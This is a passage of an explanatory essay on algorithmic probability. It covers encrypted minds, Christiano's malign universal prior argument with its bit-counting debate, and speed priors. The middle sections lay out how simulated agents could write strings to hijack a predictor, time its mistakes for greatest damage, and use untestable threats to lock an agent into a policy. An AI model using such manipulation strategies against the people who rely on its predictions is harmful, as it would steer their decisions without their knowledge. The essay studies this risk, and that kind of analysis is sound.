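With a 256-bit key, path B accounts for the key with extra running time and path C with extra bits of description, while on path A neither is needed. Jessicata is unsure but favours B or C, both of which imply that strict physicalism (here, the view that physics is all there is) is false.

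The argument depends on the word "efficiently". Under step 4, the physical state determines the mind, and a search through all the keys would recover it. In the comments on *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications*, one reader compares the encrypted mind to a rainbow. Perhaps nobody could efficiently calculate a rainbow's appearance from the positions of all the particles in the air, but we don't conclude that its appearance exceeds physics. Jessicata doubts that the rainbow is hard to compute in the same way, but says that if it is, it raises the same trilemma.

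Another reader points out that the laws of quantum mechanics are reversible. If they always hold, the present state of the universe still contains the key, scattered through the heat released by destroying it. Running the laws backwards would recover the key in roughly the time the universe took to reach this state, far less than 2^256 trials would take. Jessicata replies that a mind can't depend on heat that is now light years away. So step 10 needs an assumption about locality as well as a secure cipher.

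The universal prior makes it even easier, because a hypothesis that computes a world has also computed its past, including the moment when the key was last beside the machine. Given the machine's address, specifying a spot within about ten metres and ten years of it takes roughly 80 bits, plus the code to read the key. Jessicata accepts in the comments that for Solomonoff induction, "reality" would include the program's entire history. Path C then needs nothing exotic, except in the very unlikely case of an encrypted mind that arose by chance and never had a key.

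In November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that bears on step 6. It solves some structured-lattice problems of size n in about n^(log n) steps. Structured lattices have special algebraic properties that make encryption more efficient (Ryan, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, 2026), and they include the ideal lattices used in Gentry's scheme (Aaronson, *My long, complexity-theoretic journey*). The algorithm still takes more than polynomial time, so it does not contradict step 6 as stated. But for n of about a million, it takes about 2^400 steps, ignoring constants, compared with 2^1,000,000 for an attack that takes 2^n steps. The constants are enormous at present. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that attacking even the smallest US standards would take far more than 2^1000 quantum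 operations. Anthropic found no faster attack on unstructured lattices, which can also support homomorphic encryption.

Encrypted data may also hide more than one mind. Wegloop and Vach, in *Ambiguous encryption implies that consciousness cannot be simulated*, construct encrypted data that gives two different messages under two different keys. A toy cipher can do this by decrypting a number to 0 if dividing it by the key leaves an even remainder, and to 1 if the remainder is odd. The number 10 then decrypts to 0 with the key 5 and to 1 with the key 7. Wegloop and Vach argue that a computer running a simulated person on such data would have to produce two incompatible experiences, and conclude that no computer can simulate consciousness.

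The conclusion is too strong because, as they recognise, the computer could instead be said to produce both experiences. They object that almost any physical process would then produce many experiences. A preference for short or fast decoders would exclude most of these, but it doesn't favour either of two keys of the same length. Such ambiguity also has to be built in deliberately, since the ASCII calculation shows that an ordinary encrypted text of 1,000 characters almost certainly has only one readable decryption under a 256-bit key.

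### Does decoding time count?

The case against computationalism starts from Solomonoff induction, which ignores running time, so its supporters can't object that a search for the right decoding would take too long. They have to assume that no short, computable definition of implementation exists. If they penalize running time after all, they give up their first premise, and the penalty may be smaller than they expect. If the search can confirm each of the five layers separately, the penalty is about 10,002 bits instead of 50,000, for the same reason that a million keys add only 20 bits to the penalty for one key.

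Computationalists who rely on a slow search must instead assume that decoding time doesn't count. They then can't dismiss the waterfall by saying that its decoder does all the computation, but have to show that every such decoder is too long. If they set a time limit, they must say whether the decoder may have the key built in. Building it in adds 256 bits to the decoder and lets it read the encrypted mind quickly. If that isn't allowed, the mind fails the test once nobody can recover the key, which contradicts step 9.

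Jessicata's trilemma depends on the assumption that decoding time matters. When a commenter asks why it should, jessicata appeals to the speed prior, which favours hypotheses that run quickly. If the process that produces our experiences includes a hard computation, jessicata argues, that computation ought to be happening somewhere. Another commenter replies that a brain already has its own computing power, and that its experiences shouldn't need any more to be real. On that view, the encrypted computer has already done all the mind's thinking, and only an outsider who wants to know what the mind thought has to search for the key.

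## Can agents inside a simple world make their own output cheap to pick out?

A trigger shortens an address only if something writes the pattern in the right place, and random-looking dynamics almost never do that. But a short program that computes a whole world may compute inhabitants who can write the pattern there. The malign prior argument, which the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made in a 2016 blog post, is that some of them would have a reason to. If people in another world base important decisions on the universal prior, the inhabitants could influence those decisions by putting the right string where a short readout rule will read it.

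*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes a situation in which this would matter. People feed a predictor the bits from a sensor and have it predict the next ones, which will come from someone in a sealed room who is going to think for a year and then report. A good prediction gives people the results of that thinking a year early. If the prediction comes from a simulated civilisation instead, they will act on whatever that civilisation wants them to believe.

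### From simple laws to a chosen string

The argument starts from the premise that a world with life in it can have a short description. Christiano expects that Turing machines with only two to four internal states can compute worlds with rich physics. If one of these worlds runs for long enough, life may evolve and spread until intelligent agents control much of what happens there. If the agents discover that their world's physical laws are very simple, they could infer that it has a lot of weight in the universal prior and that their own actions affect what the prior predicts.

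*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) gives an example in which we are the agents. One program simulates our universe and, every hour from the year 2100, prints a 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and a 0 if there isn't. We could control its output by moving iron. Because the program is long, it has hardly any weight, so agents who wanted influence would look for the shortest programs that read something they control. In Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by a simple rule, these might be programs that read cells close to the starting pattern.

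To decide what to write, the agents search other worlds for people who are about to use the universal prior for an important decision, and work out what data those people will have fed into it. They write exactly that data, followed by the continuation that suits the agents. A program that reads this string has predicted all the data correctly, so it keeps its full weight until the decision.

All of this planning adds only to running time. The program consists of the laws, the starting conditions and the readout rule, and its length is the same whether the inhabitants simulate a billion other worlds or never evolve. It also needs no extra instruction to predict correctly for N bits and then mislead, because the agents decide when to switch and their decision follows from the laws. This answers an objection Xu considers, that such a program must be longer than one that keeps predicting correctly.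 In a later restatement of the argument, Vlad Mikulik points out that the universal prior doesn't limit how long the agents can think first, so they could come close to an exhaustive search of all possible civilisations.

The shortest program that produces our observations could do so by simulating someone else's world. Xu illustrates the idea with an invented version of the programming language Python, in which every letter and digit must be typed ten times unless it is inside quotation marks. The shortest way to write almost any long program is then to put ordinary Python in quotation marks and pass it to exec, a command that runs quoted text. Typing "exec" takes 40 letters instead of 4, but the quoted code is its normal length. If the invented language had safety features that ordinary Python lacks, nearly all the shortest programs would bypass them.

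### The sum for each side

Suppose the data come from a camera. The intended hypothesis computes our world and reads the camera, so its length is

W + A + R,

where W is the length of our world's laws and starting conditions, A is the camera's address, and R is the code that turns the physics at that address into the camera's bits. The rival hypothesis computes the agents' world and reads what they wrote. Its length is

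W′ + O + M + T.

Here W′ describes the agents' world, and O specifies where and how to read their output. M allows for the chance that the agents don't try. If one civilisation in a thousand would try, M is 10 bits. T is the number of bits needed to choose the target, since the agents write different strings for different predictors, perhaps in different places, and the program must pick out the string meant for us.

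T may be large, because our world is only one of the many that the agents might want to influence. If they pay attention to worlds in proportion to their prior weight, picking out ours takes about W bits. Picking out our predictor from the important ones in our world takes a further A* bits. W is then on both sides and cancels, and the rival is shorter if

W′ + O + M < (A − A*) + R.

The left side is the number of bits needed to describe agents who write in a readable place, and the right side is the number they save. A camera that guides an important decision is no easier to locate in physics than any other object of its size, so the intended hypothesis has to give its full address. The agents have looked inside our world, so they can ignore everything that doesn't matter to them. If only one place in a quadrillion matters, A* is about 50 bits shorter than A, because a quadrillion is about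 2^50. The agents also save R, because during the run they worked out how the camera encodes its data.

If we use some numbers from earlier sections, the saving could be much larger than 50 bits. An address in the observable universe accurate to a millimetre and a millisecond takes about 366 bits. If our world contains a million important predictions, A* is 20 bits and the agents save 346 bits. If R is 2,000 bits, the right side is then 2,346 bits.

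Xu estimates the left side using code golf, a hobby in which people compete to write the shortest program for a task. Code-golf programs for the Game of Life range from 6 to 96 bytes, and a friend of Xu's judges that the shortest contains about 4 bytes of information. Xu adds 8 bytes for a starting pattern within an 8-by-8 square and 2 for the readout rule, then rounds the total up to 16 bytes, or 128 bits. With 10 bits for M, the rival would be 2,208 bits shorter than the intended hypothesis, which would give it an overwhelming advantage.

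But the 8 bytes for the starting pattern are a guess. Xu notes that a 10-cell pattern can grow forever, but evolving intelligence requires far more than that, and nobody knows whether any 8-by-8 pattern does it. Xu estimates the total at 10 to 1,000 bytes. At 1,000 bytes, or 8,000 bits, the intended hypothesis would be shorter by 5,664 bits.

Xu thinks even 1,000 bytes is small, because the data would include at least a megabyte of facts about who is using the prior and what for. This comparison is misleading because a megabyte is the length of the facts written out, and a program that computes our world and reads it at the right place can produce them from far fewer bits. If the facts include the results of quantum chance, those bits can't be compressed, but the rival program has to reproduce them too. So the agents have to beat a program of perhaps a few thousand bits, not eight million.

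People in different worlds will choose different universal machines, and the agents can also concentrate on people whose machine happens to give the agents' own world a short description. Xu guesses that between one world in a million and one in a billion uses such a machine. Ignoring all the others reduces T by 20 to 30 bits, a reduction that people in this debate call the anthropic update. As a defence, Xu suggests letting some precise and obscure historical record determine the machine. The agents would then have to simulate our history in great detail to find out whether our machine gives their world a short description.

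### How would the agents know where to write?

In a 2021 response to Christiano, Michael Cohen argued that the agents could never learn what their world prints. Cohen pictures a machine that computes on work tapes and prints on a separate output tape. Nothing on the work tapes can read the output tape, so agents living on a work tape have no evidence about it. For every program that prints a 1 under certain conditions, an equally long one prints a 0 instead. In Cohen's example, the machine has 80 places in its instructions where it might print a 0, print a 1 or do nothing. That makes 3^80 possibilities, or about 127 bits of uncertainty, which the agents can't reduce however clever they are.

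Christiano replies that the agents don't have to know, as long as some short programs read what they write. A program that reads their 1s as 0s fails to match the data and is ruled out almost at once, so it doesn't skew our prediction. The symmetry between 0 and 1 halves the weight of the agents' programs, but it does the same to programs that read the camera.

He adds that a camera's data is very hard to read. It might be stored as magnetised spots on a hard drive that is moving through space on a planet, and a program needs many extra instructions to extract it. The people who built the camera weren't trying to make it easy to read from the underlying physics. The agents could write the same string in clumps of matter the size of stars, in the most energetic collisions in their world's history, and on a quadrillion copies of the camera, and a program that read any one of these would serve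 their purpose. This seems a good answer to Cohen's objection, because the agents need only make O smaller than A + R, and they can do that despite their uncertainty about the output tape.

Timing is harder because the simplest readout rules start at the first step, long before any agents have evolved. Xu answers that the camera didn't exist at the first step either, so the intended hypothesis must also specify a starting time. Some huge step numbers have short descriptions, but agents must still exist when those steps are reached, and a world that has reached equilibrium contains none. A trigger pattern avoids this problem because the agents can write it whenever they are ready, and the long row of zeros in the earlier example took only about 17 bits to specify.

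The agents also need enough computing power. A commenter on Charlie Steiner's estimates of the lengths of both hypotheses objected that the agents must finish all their computing before the output location, which might require a world much more complex than ours. Steiner replied that a very short program can run every other program, as Schmidhuber's Great Programmer does. The commenter answered that this slows the programs down enormously, so it doesn't show that the agents can do much thinking before the first place where their output can be read. A trigger removes this deadline, but the agents' physics must still allow computers that can simulate whole worlds, and ours may not.

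Running time doesn't affect the universal prior, but it matters to the agents, because a computer that simulates our world can't be doing something else they value. Xu suggests that the simulation might still be worthwhile, since the same work could give them influence over many worlds. They could also reduce the expected computing time by leaving the decision to chance. If a civilisation goes ahead with probability 1 per cent, this adds only 7 bits to M.

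Cohen objects that a sensible agent gains nothing by gambling like this, because a 1 per cent chance of buying shoes costs, on average, a hundredth of the price and delivers a hundredth of the shoes. Christiano replies that influence isn't proportional to weight. If the agents' programs outweigh the intended hypothesis by a thousand to one, they control 99.9 per cent of the prediction, and halving their weight only reduces that to 99.8 per cent. Xu makes a similar point about a hundred civilisations with incompatible goals. If they all tried at once, their efforts might cancel out, but each could instead try with a 1 per cent chance.

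### A program that makes the same saving without agents

In the other objection, Cohen accepts that the agents save bits by aiming only at important strings, but argues that if this saving is so easy to describe, a program could make it directly. That program would run through the same worlds, find the strings that matter to decision-makers, and predict the data from those. It has no agents who might later mislead us, so if it is shorter than the agents' program, the universal prior is mostly safe.

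Christiano answers that the direct program would have to contain a definition of the universal prior, which means describing a programming language within itself. He thinks this usually takes far more bits than describing the simplest worlds with life. The agents don't need the definition in advance because they work it out for themselves. Cohen suspects that the agents have the same overhead in another form, since a world that can evolve advanced agents must itself be capable of very general computation.

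Cohen eventually gave a numerical estimate for each step, with a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the estimate he would reach after another hour's thought.

| Step | Best guess in bits | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Agents evolve | 18 | 10–50 |
| The program prints nothing before they are ready | 18 | 10–30 |
| They guess well about where to write | 40 | 18–150 |
| They decide to copy important strings | 15 | 8–35 |
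| They decide to mislead | 5 | 1–12 |
| All five steps | 96 | – |
| Direct program | 30 | 18–100 |

On these figures, the direct program is 66 bits shorter and the agents have practically no influence. After further discussion, Cohen reduced the third figure to 25, which leaves a gap of 51 bits. Christiano found the fourth and fifth figures surprisingly high, since together they imply that only one civilisation in a million tries to mislead anyone. Without those two figures, which total 20 bits, the gap would be 31 bits, which still favours the direct program by about two billion to one.

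Christiano also proposed a shortcut for the other side, in which a program could search many worlds for marks that agents have deliberately made to attract attention, just as Cohen's program searches for important decisions. He thinks such marks must be easier to recognise than importance. Cohen put the difference at 8 to 15 bits.

Neither of them derived any of these numbers from a program, and the ranges are wide enough to reverse the result. At the low end of every range, the agents need 47 bits, while the direct program could need 100. A hundred bits is about twelve characters of text, so switching to a different universal machine could easily change the totals by more than the gap between them.

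### How many people use the prior?

Steiner was sceptical at first, because there seemed to be too many complicated worlds for the inhabitants of a few simple ones to manipulate. He changed his mind after estimating the lengths of the descriptions involved. Someone who takes in 10 million bits a second for 80 years has more than 10^16 bits of experience to explain. A description of the Earth's roughly 10^51 electrons is far too long to help, so the intended hypothesis has to compute the entire universe and find the person in it. He guesses that the universe's laws might take a few hundred bits and the design of a simple computer less than a few thousand. The working parts of human DNA come to about 10^8 bits.

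That leaves the code that picks out one person from everyone of the same design, whereas the agents only have to pick out one person from those who use the universal prior. If everybody uses it, the two codes are equally long, so A − A* is zero and the agents' extra world is only a disadvantage. If you are the first person in your universe to use it and your decision is important, the agents' code is very short and you should expect manipulation.

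Steiner's code for one person also includes the outcomes of quantum chance, which could reach 10^8 bits if the person listened to a Geiger counter for a few years. Most of these bits probably don't help the agents. If the wavefunction never collapses, the first use of the prior happens in a vast number of branches, each with different data, so the agents also have to specify the right branch. These bits then cancel, as they did in the comparison of quantum theories.

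Wei Dai, whose objection to many worlds appeared earlier, has a version of the argument in which even the laws are the same on both sides. Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, quotes it in full. Predictoria is a planet whose inhabitants use the universal prior. Adversaria is a civilisation in another universe with the same laws P and different starting conditions. It builds a trillion full-size physical copies of Predictoria, each with hidden nanobots that can interfere at crucial moments. The shortest programs for the original and for one of the copies have lengths of about

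K(P) + K(start of Predictoria's universe | P) + K(pointer to the planet | …)

K(P) + K(start of Adversaria's universe | P) + K(pointer to the copy | …),

where the bar means "given" and the dots stand for everything specified earlier in the sum. Adversaria's technology isn't in the second sum because it develops from the starting conditions. Dai concludes that each copy has about the same weight as the original, so together the copies have far more.

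If the pointers are coordinates, this is right. Each copy occupies its own region of space, so it has its own address, and a trillion addresses of equal length have the same total weight as one that is 40 bits shorter. If the shortest pointers are instead positions in a list of simulations, the copies share the list's weight, and making more of them adds no weight. In the comments, Wyeth says that a trillion simulations certainly don't have a trillion times the weight of one. This version of the sum also leaves out that Adversaria must divide its effort among all the planets it might want to influence.

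An uneventful past would not necessarily reassure Predictoria. Dai suggests that Adversaria could stop each simulation soon after interfering with it and use the resources to run a new copy that matches Predictoria's latest history. The copies would then keep their weight even though Predictoria had never seen anything unusual. Wyeth expects the fear to fade eventually. Moments that are easy to single out have short descriptions, and there are few short descriptions, so such moments become rarer over time. Each one that passes without interference counts against the copies. But complexity grows so slowly with time that the threat could affect Predictoria's decisions for many years.

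### Why Wyeth changed sides

Wyeth used to think that if the universal prior gave a high probability to being in a simulation, then we should too, because this was correct reasoning and not an attack. Wyeth's view changed because the prior doesn't include the assumption that a computer is doing the predicting. Under the prior, the data might as well come from inside a star or a cloud of dust. We know that anything that makes predictions in our universe must be part of it, and is probably attached to a robot or a brain. A hypothesis about our universe needs bits to specify this. Adversaria simulates only decision-makers, so the hypothesis that the data come from Adversaria needs fewer.

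In a review posted below Xu's essay, Vanessa Kosoy traces the problem to the same source. She thinks the danger arises for any powerful reasoner that prefers simple hypotheses and requires each one to predict the reasoner's own observations directly, and that it depends little on the details of the universal prior. Such hypotheses need what she calls bridge rules, which serve the same purpose as the address and the readout rule, and the simulators can make those rules short.

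Wyeth still sees many obstacles. Adversaria must have simple laws and evolve intelligent life fairly soon, because later times take more bits to specify. Its inhabitants need a lot of computing power. They also have to care a lot about what happens in other computable worlds, which Wyeth suspects is a philosophical mistake, and they may have to coordinate with civilisations elsewhere attempting the same thing. Predictoria should be computable and preferably simple, and its inhabitants have to be able to reason about Adversaria.

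The obstacles on Adversaria's side can be measured in bits. If there are six and one world in eight overcomes each, M rises by 18 bits, which matters only if the two sides are already close. Xu remarks that the argument needs just one suitable world to exist. But if there is an obstacle that no simple world can overcome, for example because no physics with a short description allows enough computing, then shortening the address won't help. Wyeth guesses that the universal prior probably isn't malign in practice.

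### Many simulations or one short address

Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, makes the same case without measuring program length. In a thought experiment, humanity asks an honest, superintelligent oracle whether the President will be happier in ten years after a war with neighbouring aliens or after giving in to their demands for territory. By any normal calculation, the President will be happier after a war. But the oracle reasons that simulating only an oracle takes very little computation, so there may be millions of simulated oracles for each real one. It concludes that most simulators would probably have values closer to the aliens' than to ours, and would arrange for their simulated oracles to see a happy President after a surrender. The oracle therefore predicts that the President will be happier after surrendering.

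In this story, the simulators get their influence from the number of copies they run. In Christiano's version, they might write a single copy in a place with a very short address. Matolcsi thinks the arguments are otherwise the same, and that talk of the universal prior has mostly caused confusion.

The story shows that someone could mislead a predictor that doesn't use program length. But the story needs a way to count observers, and an infinite universe may contain infinitely many simulated oracles and infinitely many real ones. Matolcsi then falls back on weighting observers by description length, which brings back the sum of bits and all its uncertain terms.

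Matolcsi also sees a problem with the question put to the oracle. A decision about territory matters much more if the territory is real, and a probability alone doesn't reflect this. If the oracle has a one in a million chance of being real, but a billion times as much is at stake if it is, then someone who cares about the total consequences should give the real case a thousand times as much weight as the simulated one. Matolcsi would bet this way even while believing that the present moment is probably simulated. The universal prior can't weigh the stakes, because it only predicts what comes next.

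### What the error bound still allows

Suppose someone had the true universal prior, and the agents' programs outweighed the intended hypothesis by 2^30, about a billion to one. The predictor would be right as long as the agents copied the data. When they departed from it, the predictor would give the true continuation a probability of about one in a billion and lose 30 bits. The true continuation would then rule out every program that had made the false prediction.

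The error bound from the first section still holds. If the intended hypothesis is 3,000 bits long, the total extra loss over all time is at most about 3,000 bits, so the predictor can make no more than a hundred mistakes of this size. That would be an excellent record for forecasting the weather, but a single mistake may be enough to cause serious harm if the predictions guide decisions about which machine to build or whom to put in charge, and the agents choose when the mistake happens. One commenter on Wyeth's post trusts the bound to keep predictions accurate, while another points out that agents can stay within it and still time the errors to do the most damage.

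The bound also applies only to predictions that someone checks. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that the invariance theorem does not protect AIXI, an idealised agent that chooses its actions with a universal prior, from a badly chosen universal machine. AIXI may never explore enough to correct its bias. For any computable policy, there is a "dogmatic" prior that can keep AIXI following that policy. If the prior predicts disaster after any departure from the policy, AIXI never departs and never finds out that the prediction was false.

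Simulators could use the same trick. Wyeth notes that a promise becomes less believable when the reward fails to arrive, but a threat may stay believable for much longer because an agent that obeys never tests it. Leike and Hutter mention remedies that make the agent explore more or start with optimistic expectations, but these would help only if the agent could survive testing the threat.

### Can a computable world foresee an uncomputable predictor?

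The agents live inside a program, so they can compute only what programs can compute, which excludes the universal prior. nostalgebraist (2024), in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, argues that the malign prior argument fails for this reason. If the people in the other world really have the universal prior, the agents can influence its predictions but can't simulate that world to foresee them. If those people have only a computable approximation, the agents can simulate them, but the approximation may not include the agents' program, in which case the agents can't influence it. Practical predictors have limited computing time, so they favour programs that answer quickly, and a program that first evolves a civilisation is extremely slow.

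Simulation has another problem if the approximation does run the agents' program, because the agents are then simulating people whose predictor is simulating the agents. Each level also has to compute irrelevant stars and galaxies, so the copy of the agents at the bottom runs much more slowly than the agents themselves. The agents therefore learn which of their actions the predictor reads only long after performing it.

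Steiner's estimates include a way around the first difficulty. Suppose our world is computable except for one device that gives the universal prior's predictions. The agents can simulate everything up to the first time someone consults the device, because nothing depends on its answers until then. They can also simulate what would happen after each possible answer and choose the one they like best. They never need to compute the prior. Later consultations are harder, because the data then depend on earlier answers. If the agents can't predict those answers, each bit of them adds a bit to T, but no program can do better, so the intended hypothesis gains no relative advantage or disadvantage.

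Some replies to nostalgebraist say that the agents don't need an exact simulation. One of ten experts advising a government can often guess whose advice it will trust without simulating the government and the other nine. Some chess programs assume that both players will move at random after a certain point, and still play well. Nostalgebraist answers that small approximations sometimes change the whole result. The layer of slow air next to an aeroplane's wing is very thin, but a theory that leaves it out gives the wrong forces on the whole wing. A predictor that contains agents who reason about the predictor might be a similar case.

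Christiano and others have studied reflective oracles, mathematical devices that let machines answer questions about one another without contradiction. A reflective oracle answers at random when any definite answer would make itself false. For example, if the agents always do the opposite of what the oracle predicts, the only consistent prediction is a coin flip. One commenter suspects that any message the agents tried to send would turn into noise for this reason. Another replies that if only two of 2^100 possible actions are consistent, the oracle has still conveyed 99 bits. Neither commenter offers a formal model of the agents' situation.

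Nostalgebraist also questions the would-be manipulators' motive. If everyone lives in a computable world, the manipulators also want reliable predictions about where they are. They might all see that they would be better off if nobody wrote misleading strings, and so refrain from writing them. This wouldn't protect a world full of naive predictors, which other civilisations could exploit without fear of being exploited in return.

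Steiner concludes that the universal prior is malign, but he doesn't think this matters for any predictor we could build. A predictor that can't run the agents' world can't read what they wrote there, so it could only guess what they would want by reasoning about simple worlds in general. He doubts that this would work, because our own laws may be simple too, and nobody could have deduced from them what human beings want.

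## What changes if a prior charges for running time?

The agents in the last section can plan for as long as they like because the universal prior ignores running time. Levin complexity, named after Leonid Levin, takes it into account:

Kt(x) = min { length(p) + log2 time(p) : U(p) = x }.

As with the encrypted log, each doubling of a program's running time counts as much as one extra bit of length. Suppose hypothesis A is 300 bits long and runs for 2^400 steps, while hypothesis B is 650 bits long and runs for 2^40. At a billion steps a second, B takes 18 minutes. A would take more than 10^94 years even on a machine a billion times as fast. A is 350 bits shorter, but counting time brings A's total to 700 bits and B's to 690, so the prior favors B by 10 bits, or about a thousand to one.

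### Why one bit per doubling?

The rate comes from Levin search, a method of searching for programs. It is useful when a problem's solutions are easy to check but we don't know which program will solve it or how long to let each one run. The search runs all programs side by side and gives a program of ℓ bits a share 2^−ℓ of the time. By Kraft's inequality, the shares add up to at most 1. An ℓ-bit program that needs t steps finishes after about 2^ℓ × t total steps of the search, and the base-2 logarithm of that number is ℓ + log2 t. Kt therefore measures how long the search takes to produce x. A 20-bit program that runs for 2^20 steps and a 30-bit program that runs for 2^10 both score 40, and the search completes both after about 2^40 steps. At any other rate, the scores wouldn't match the order in which the search finishes its programs.

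Schmidhuber's *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000) adapts the method to compute everything instead of looking for one solution. In phase i, his version, FAST, runs every program of up to i bits from the beginning, for 2^(i−ℓ) steps if the program is ℓ bits long. Each phase takes about twice as long as the one before, so repeating the earlier work only doubles the total.

FAST is much quicker than the schedule Schmidhuber first gave his Great Programmer, in which the k-th program gets a share 2^−k of the steps. A 40-bit program may be the trillionth on the list, so that schedule would give it one step in 2^1,000,000,000,000, while FAST gives it about one in a trillion.

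Levin search is slower than any other way of searching through programs by at most a constant factor, but that constant can be enormous. Schmidhuber (2003), in *The New AI*, explains that if a program given a share P of the running time solves problems of size k in f(k) steps, Levin search needs at most a fixed multiple of f(k)/P steps. For a 300-bit program, 1/P is 2^300, whatever the problem's size.

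### Two speed priors

Schmidhuber's speed prior starts from the postulate that everything that takes more than t steps to compute has a total prior probability of at most about 1/t. A procedure called GUESS produces outputs with the right probabilities:

1. Toss a coin until it comes up heads. If this takes i tosses, set a budget of 2^i steps.
2. Run the universal machine. Whenever it asks for another bit of program, toss the coin to supply the bit and halve the budget.
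3. Stop when the number of steps exceeds the budget.

The speed prior S(x) is the probability that the output begins with x. For an ℓ-bit program to produce x in t steps, the coin tosses must produce the right bits, which has probability 2^−ℓ. The budget must also cover t steps after ℓ halvings, so the opening series must contain at least ℓ + log2 t tosses, which has probability about 2^−ℓ/t. The program's weight is the product of the two, about 2^−2ℓ/t.

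Each bit of length therefore counts twice. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, derive this formula and propose a variant, S_Kt, in which the weight is 2^−ℓ/t, so that each program's weight is 2 to the minus its Kt score. The choice between them can reverse a comparison:

| Measure | A | B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length alone | 300 | 650 | A by 350 bits |
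| Kt and S_Kt | 700 | 690 | B by 10 |
| Schmidhuber's speed prior | 1,000 | 1,340 | A by 340 |
| Kt on a machine that squares every running time | 1,100 | 730 | B by 370 |

Relative to length, Schmidhuber's prior penalises each doubling of running time by only half a bit, so it still strongly favours the slow hypothesis. The last row is for a machine with one tape instead of several. Using one tape can square the running time. Changing the machine alters K by at most a constant, but it can alter Kt by as much as the entire time penalty.

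S_Kt satisfies Schmidhuber's postulate exactly. If a program takes more than t steps, S_Kt divides its weight 2^−ℓ by more than t. The undivided weights add up to at most 1 by Kraft's inequality, so everything that takes more than a trillion steps to compute has a total probability below one in a trillion.

S_Kt also predicts well if the data come from a reasonably fast source. Suppose a program of ℓ bits prints the first n bits of a sequence in n^k steps. The predictor's total log loss on those bits is then at most ℓ + k log2 n. For a program as long as Gibbons's that takes n^2 steps to print n digits of pi, the bound is about 1,660 bits for the first billion digits, and running time accounts for only 60 of them. Unlike the universal prior's bound, this one grows with n, but only logarithmically.

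Filan and colleagues prove a similar result for random sources whose probabilities a program can estimate in polynomial time. If a forecaster who knows the source makes L errors on average, S_Kt makes at most 2D + 2√(LD) more, where D grows no faster than log n. With L = 10,000 and D = 50, the bound is about 1,500 extra errors. They couldn't prove this result for Schmidhuber's prior and suspect it is false there. A program that reproduces random data has to include the random bits, and his prior penalizes each of those bits twice.

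Unlike the universal prior, both speed priors are computable, but the known methods of approximating the probability of an n-bit string take exponential time for Schmidhuber's prior and doubly exponential time for S_Kt. Neither prior has a polynomial-time approximation. If one existed, a fast program could use it at every step to find and print the less likely bit. The predictor would then be wrong about every bit of an easily computed sequence, but the loss bound allows only about log n errors on such sequences. By the same argument, a predictor can't belong to a class of programs if it succeeds on every sequence that class can produce.

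### The charge is about as long as an address

Under the universal prior, a late state of a computation can have a short description if its step number has a short name or a trigger marks the place. In the earlier example of a computation 2^600 bits long, the trigger took 17 bits and a numerical address took 618. A charge for running time adds at least 600 bits to both, which brings the trigger to at least 617 bits, about what the address took without the charge.

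Herrmann and Schmidhuber give a picture that explains why the figures agree. In the usual story, a monkey types programs at random. Under the speed prior, the monkey must type the maximum running time before the program. Typing a number near t takes about log2 t bits, which is also the length of the address of a typical step near t. The monkey must type the number in full even if it has a short description, so reaching a state at step 2^600 takes about 600 bits.

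Charging for running time greatly reduces the weight of the distant future. Under UDASSA, the period around 10^100 years from now has about a sixth of the measure of the present period, because its many moments largely make up for their longer addresses. Dividing by running time reduces that measure by another factor of about 10^90. Schmidhuber similarly concludes that the probability that the universe will last 2^n times longer than it has so far is at most 2^−n. As he notes in the 2000 paper, this assumes that later states are no easier to compute than earlier ones.

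Yet the charge is small for a program that computes an entire universe like ours. If the program updates every Planck-sized cell once per Planck time, it performs about 2^817 updates, so a logarithmic charge adds 817 bits, the same length as the longest address in the visible universe. Adding the charge and such an address to Hutter's rough figure of 16,000 bits for the laws gives a total of less than 18,000 bits. A verbatim copy of a camera recording made at a million bits per second is longer than that after a fiftieth of a second. A logarithmic charge therefore does not rule out whole-universe programs, at least if a classical computer can update each cell in a few steps.

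### A hard limit

A hard time limit removes long-running programs altogether. Suppose we keep the weights 2^−length but consider only programs that finish within 2^100 steps, about 40,000 years of computing at a billion billion steps a second. B is still allowed, but A and every program that computes our universe cell by cell get zero weight, so only hypotheses that predict the data by some shortcut remain.

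Filan and colleagues compare S_Kt with a predictor that Vladimir Vovk described in 1989, which limits how many bits of program a hypothesis may read and how many steps it may take. Both limits are set in advance as functions of n, the length of the data. Vovk proved that for suitable limits there is a predictor that runs in polynomial time and learns every source within them. This is an advantage over S_Kt, which takes far longer to compute. But if the limit is n^2 steps and the true source needs n^3, Vovk's guarantee does not apply, however much data arrives. S_Kt can learn from sources that need n^2 or n^3 steps without anyone choosing a limit in advance.

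### Is the charge a belief about the world?

Someone might charge for running time because slow worlds are less likely to exist, or because slow hypotheses are too expensive to use.

Schmidhuber argues for the first reason. His original Great Programmer had no time limit, but in the 2000 paper he supposes that whoever computes the universes has finite resources and uses the fastest method, FAST. An observer in one of these universes knows the computation has reached a phase late enough to include the observer, but not how much further it will go. Since each phase takes twice as much computation as the one before, he thinks it reasonable to consider each phase half as likely as the one before. In a lecture, Serious Science's *Speed Prior*, he compares this with the data on an ordinary computer, most of which took microseconds to compute, some seconds, and very little days.

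The comparison is weak because files take little time to compute when people are waiting for them and paying for the electricity, and we have no evidence that the universe is computed under similar constraints. Even if we accept a Great Programmer with limited computing resources, that doesn't determine how fast probability should fall as running time grows. Doubling the running time might halve the probability, or reduce it by a tenth or by nine tenths. Levin search makes one bit per doubling the natural rate for somebody looking for a program, but that isn't a reason to think that the probability of a world existing falls at the same rate.

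The second reason comes from comparing how well the two priors predict. S_Kt is computable, so the universal prior includes it as one of its hypotheses. If a program for S_Kt is 2,000 bits long, the universal predictor's total loss is at most about 2,000 bits greater than that of S_Kt, even if the world favours fast programs. But if the data come from a program with a busy-beaver running time, the loss bound for S_Kt becomes useless, because the logarithm of that time can exceed any computable function of the program's length. A reasoner with unlimited computing power would therefore risk little by ignoring running time and might lose a great deal by penalising long running times.

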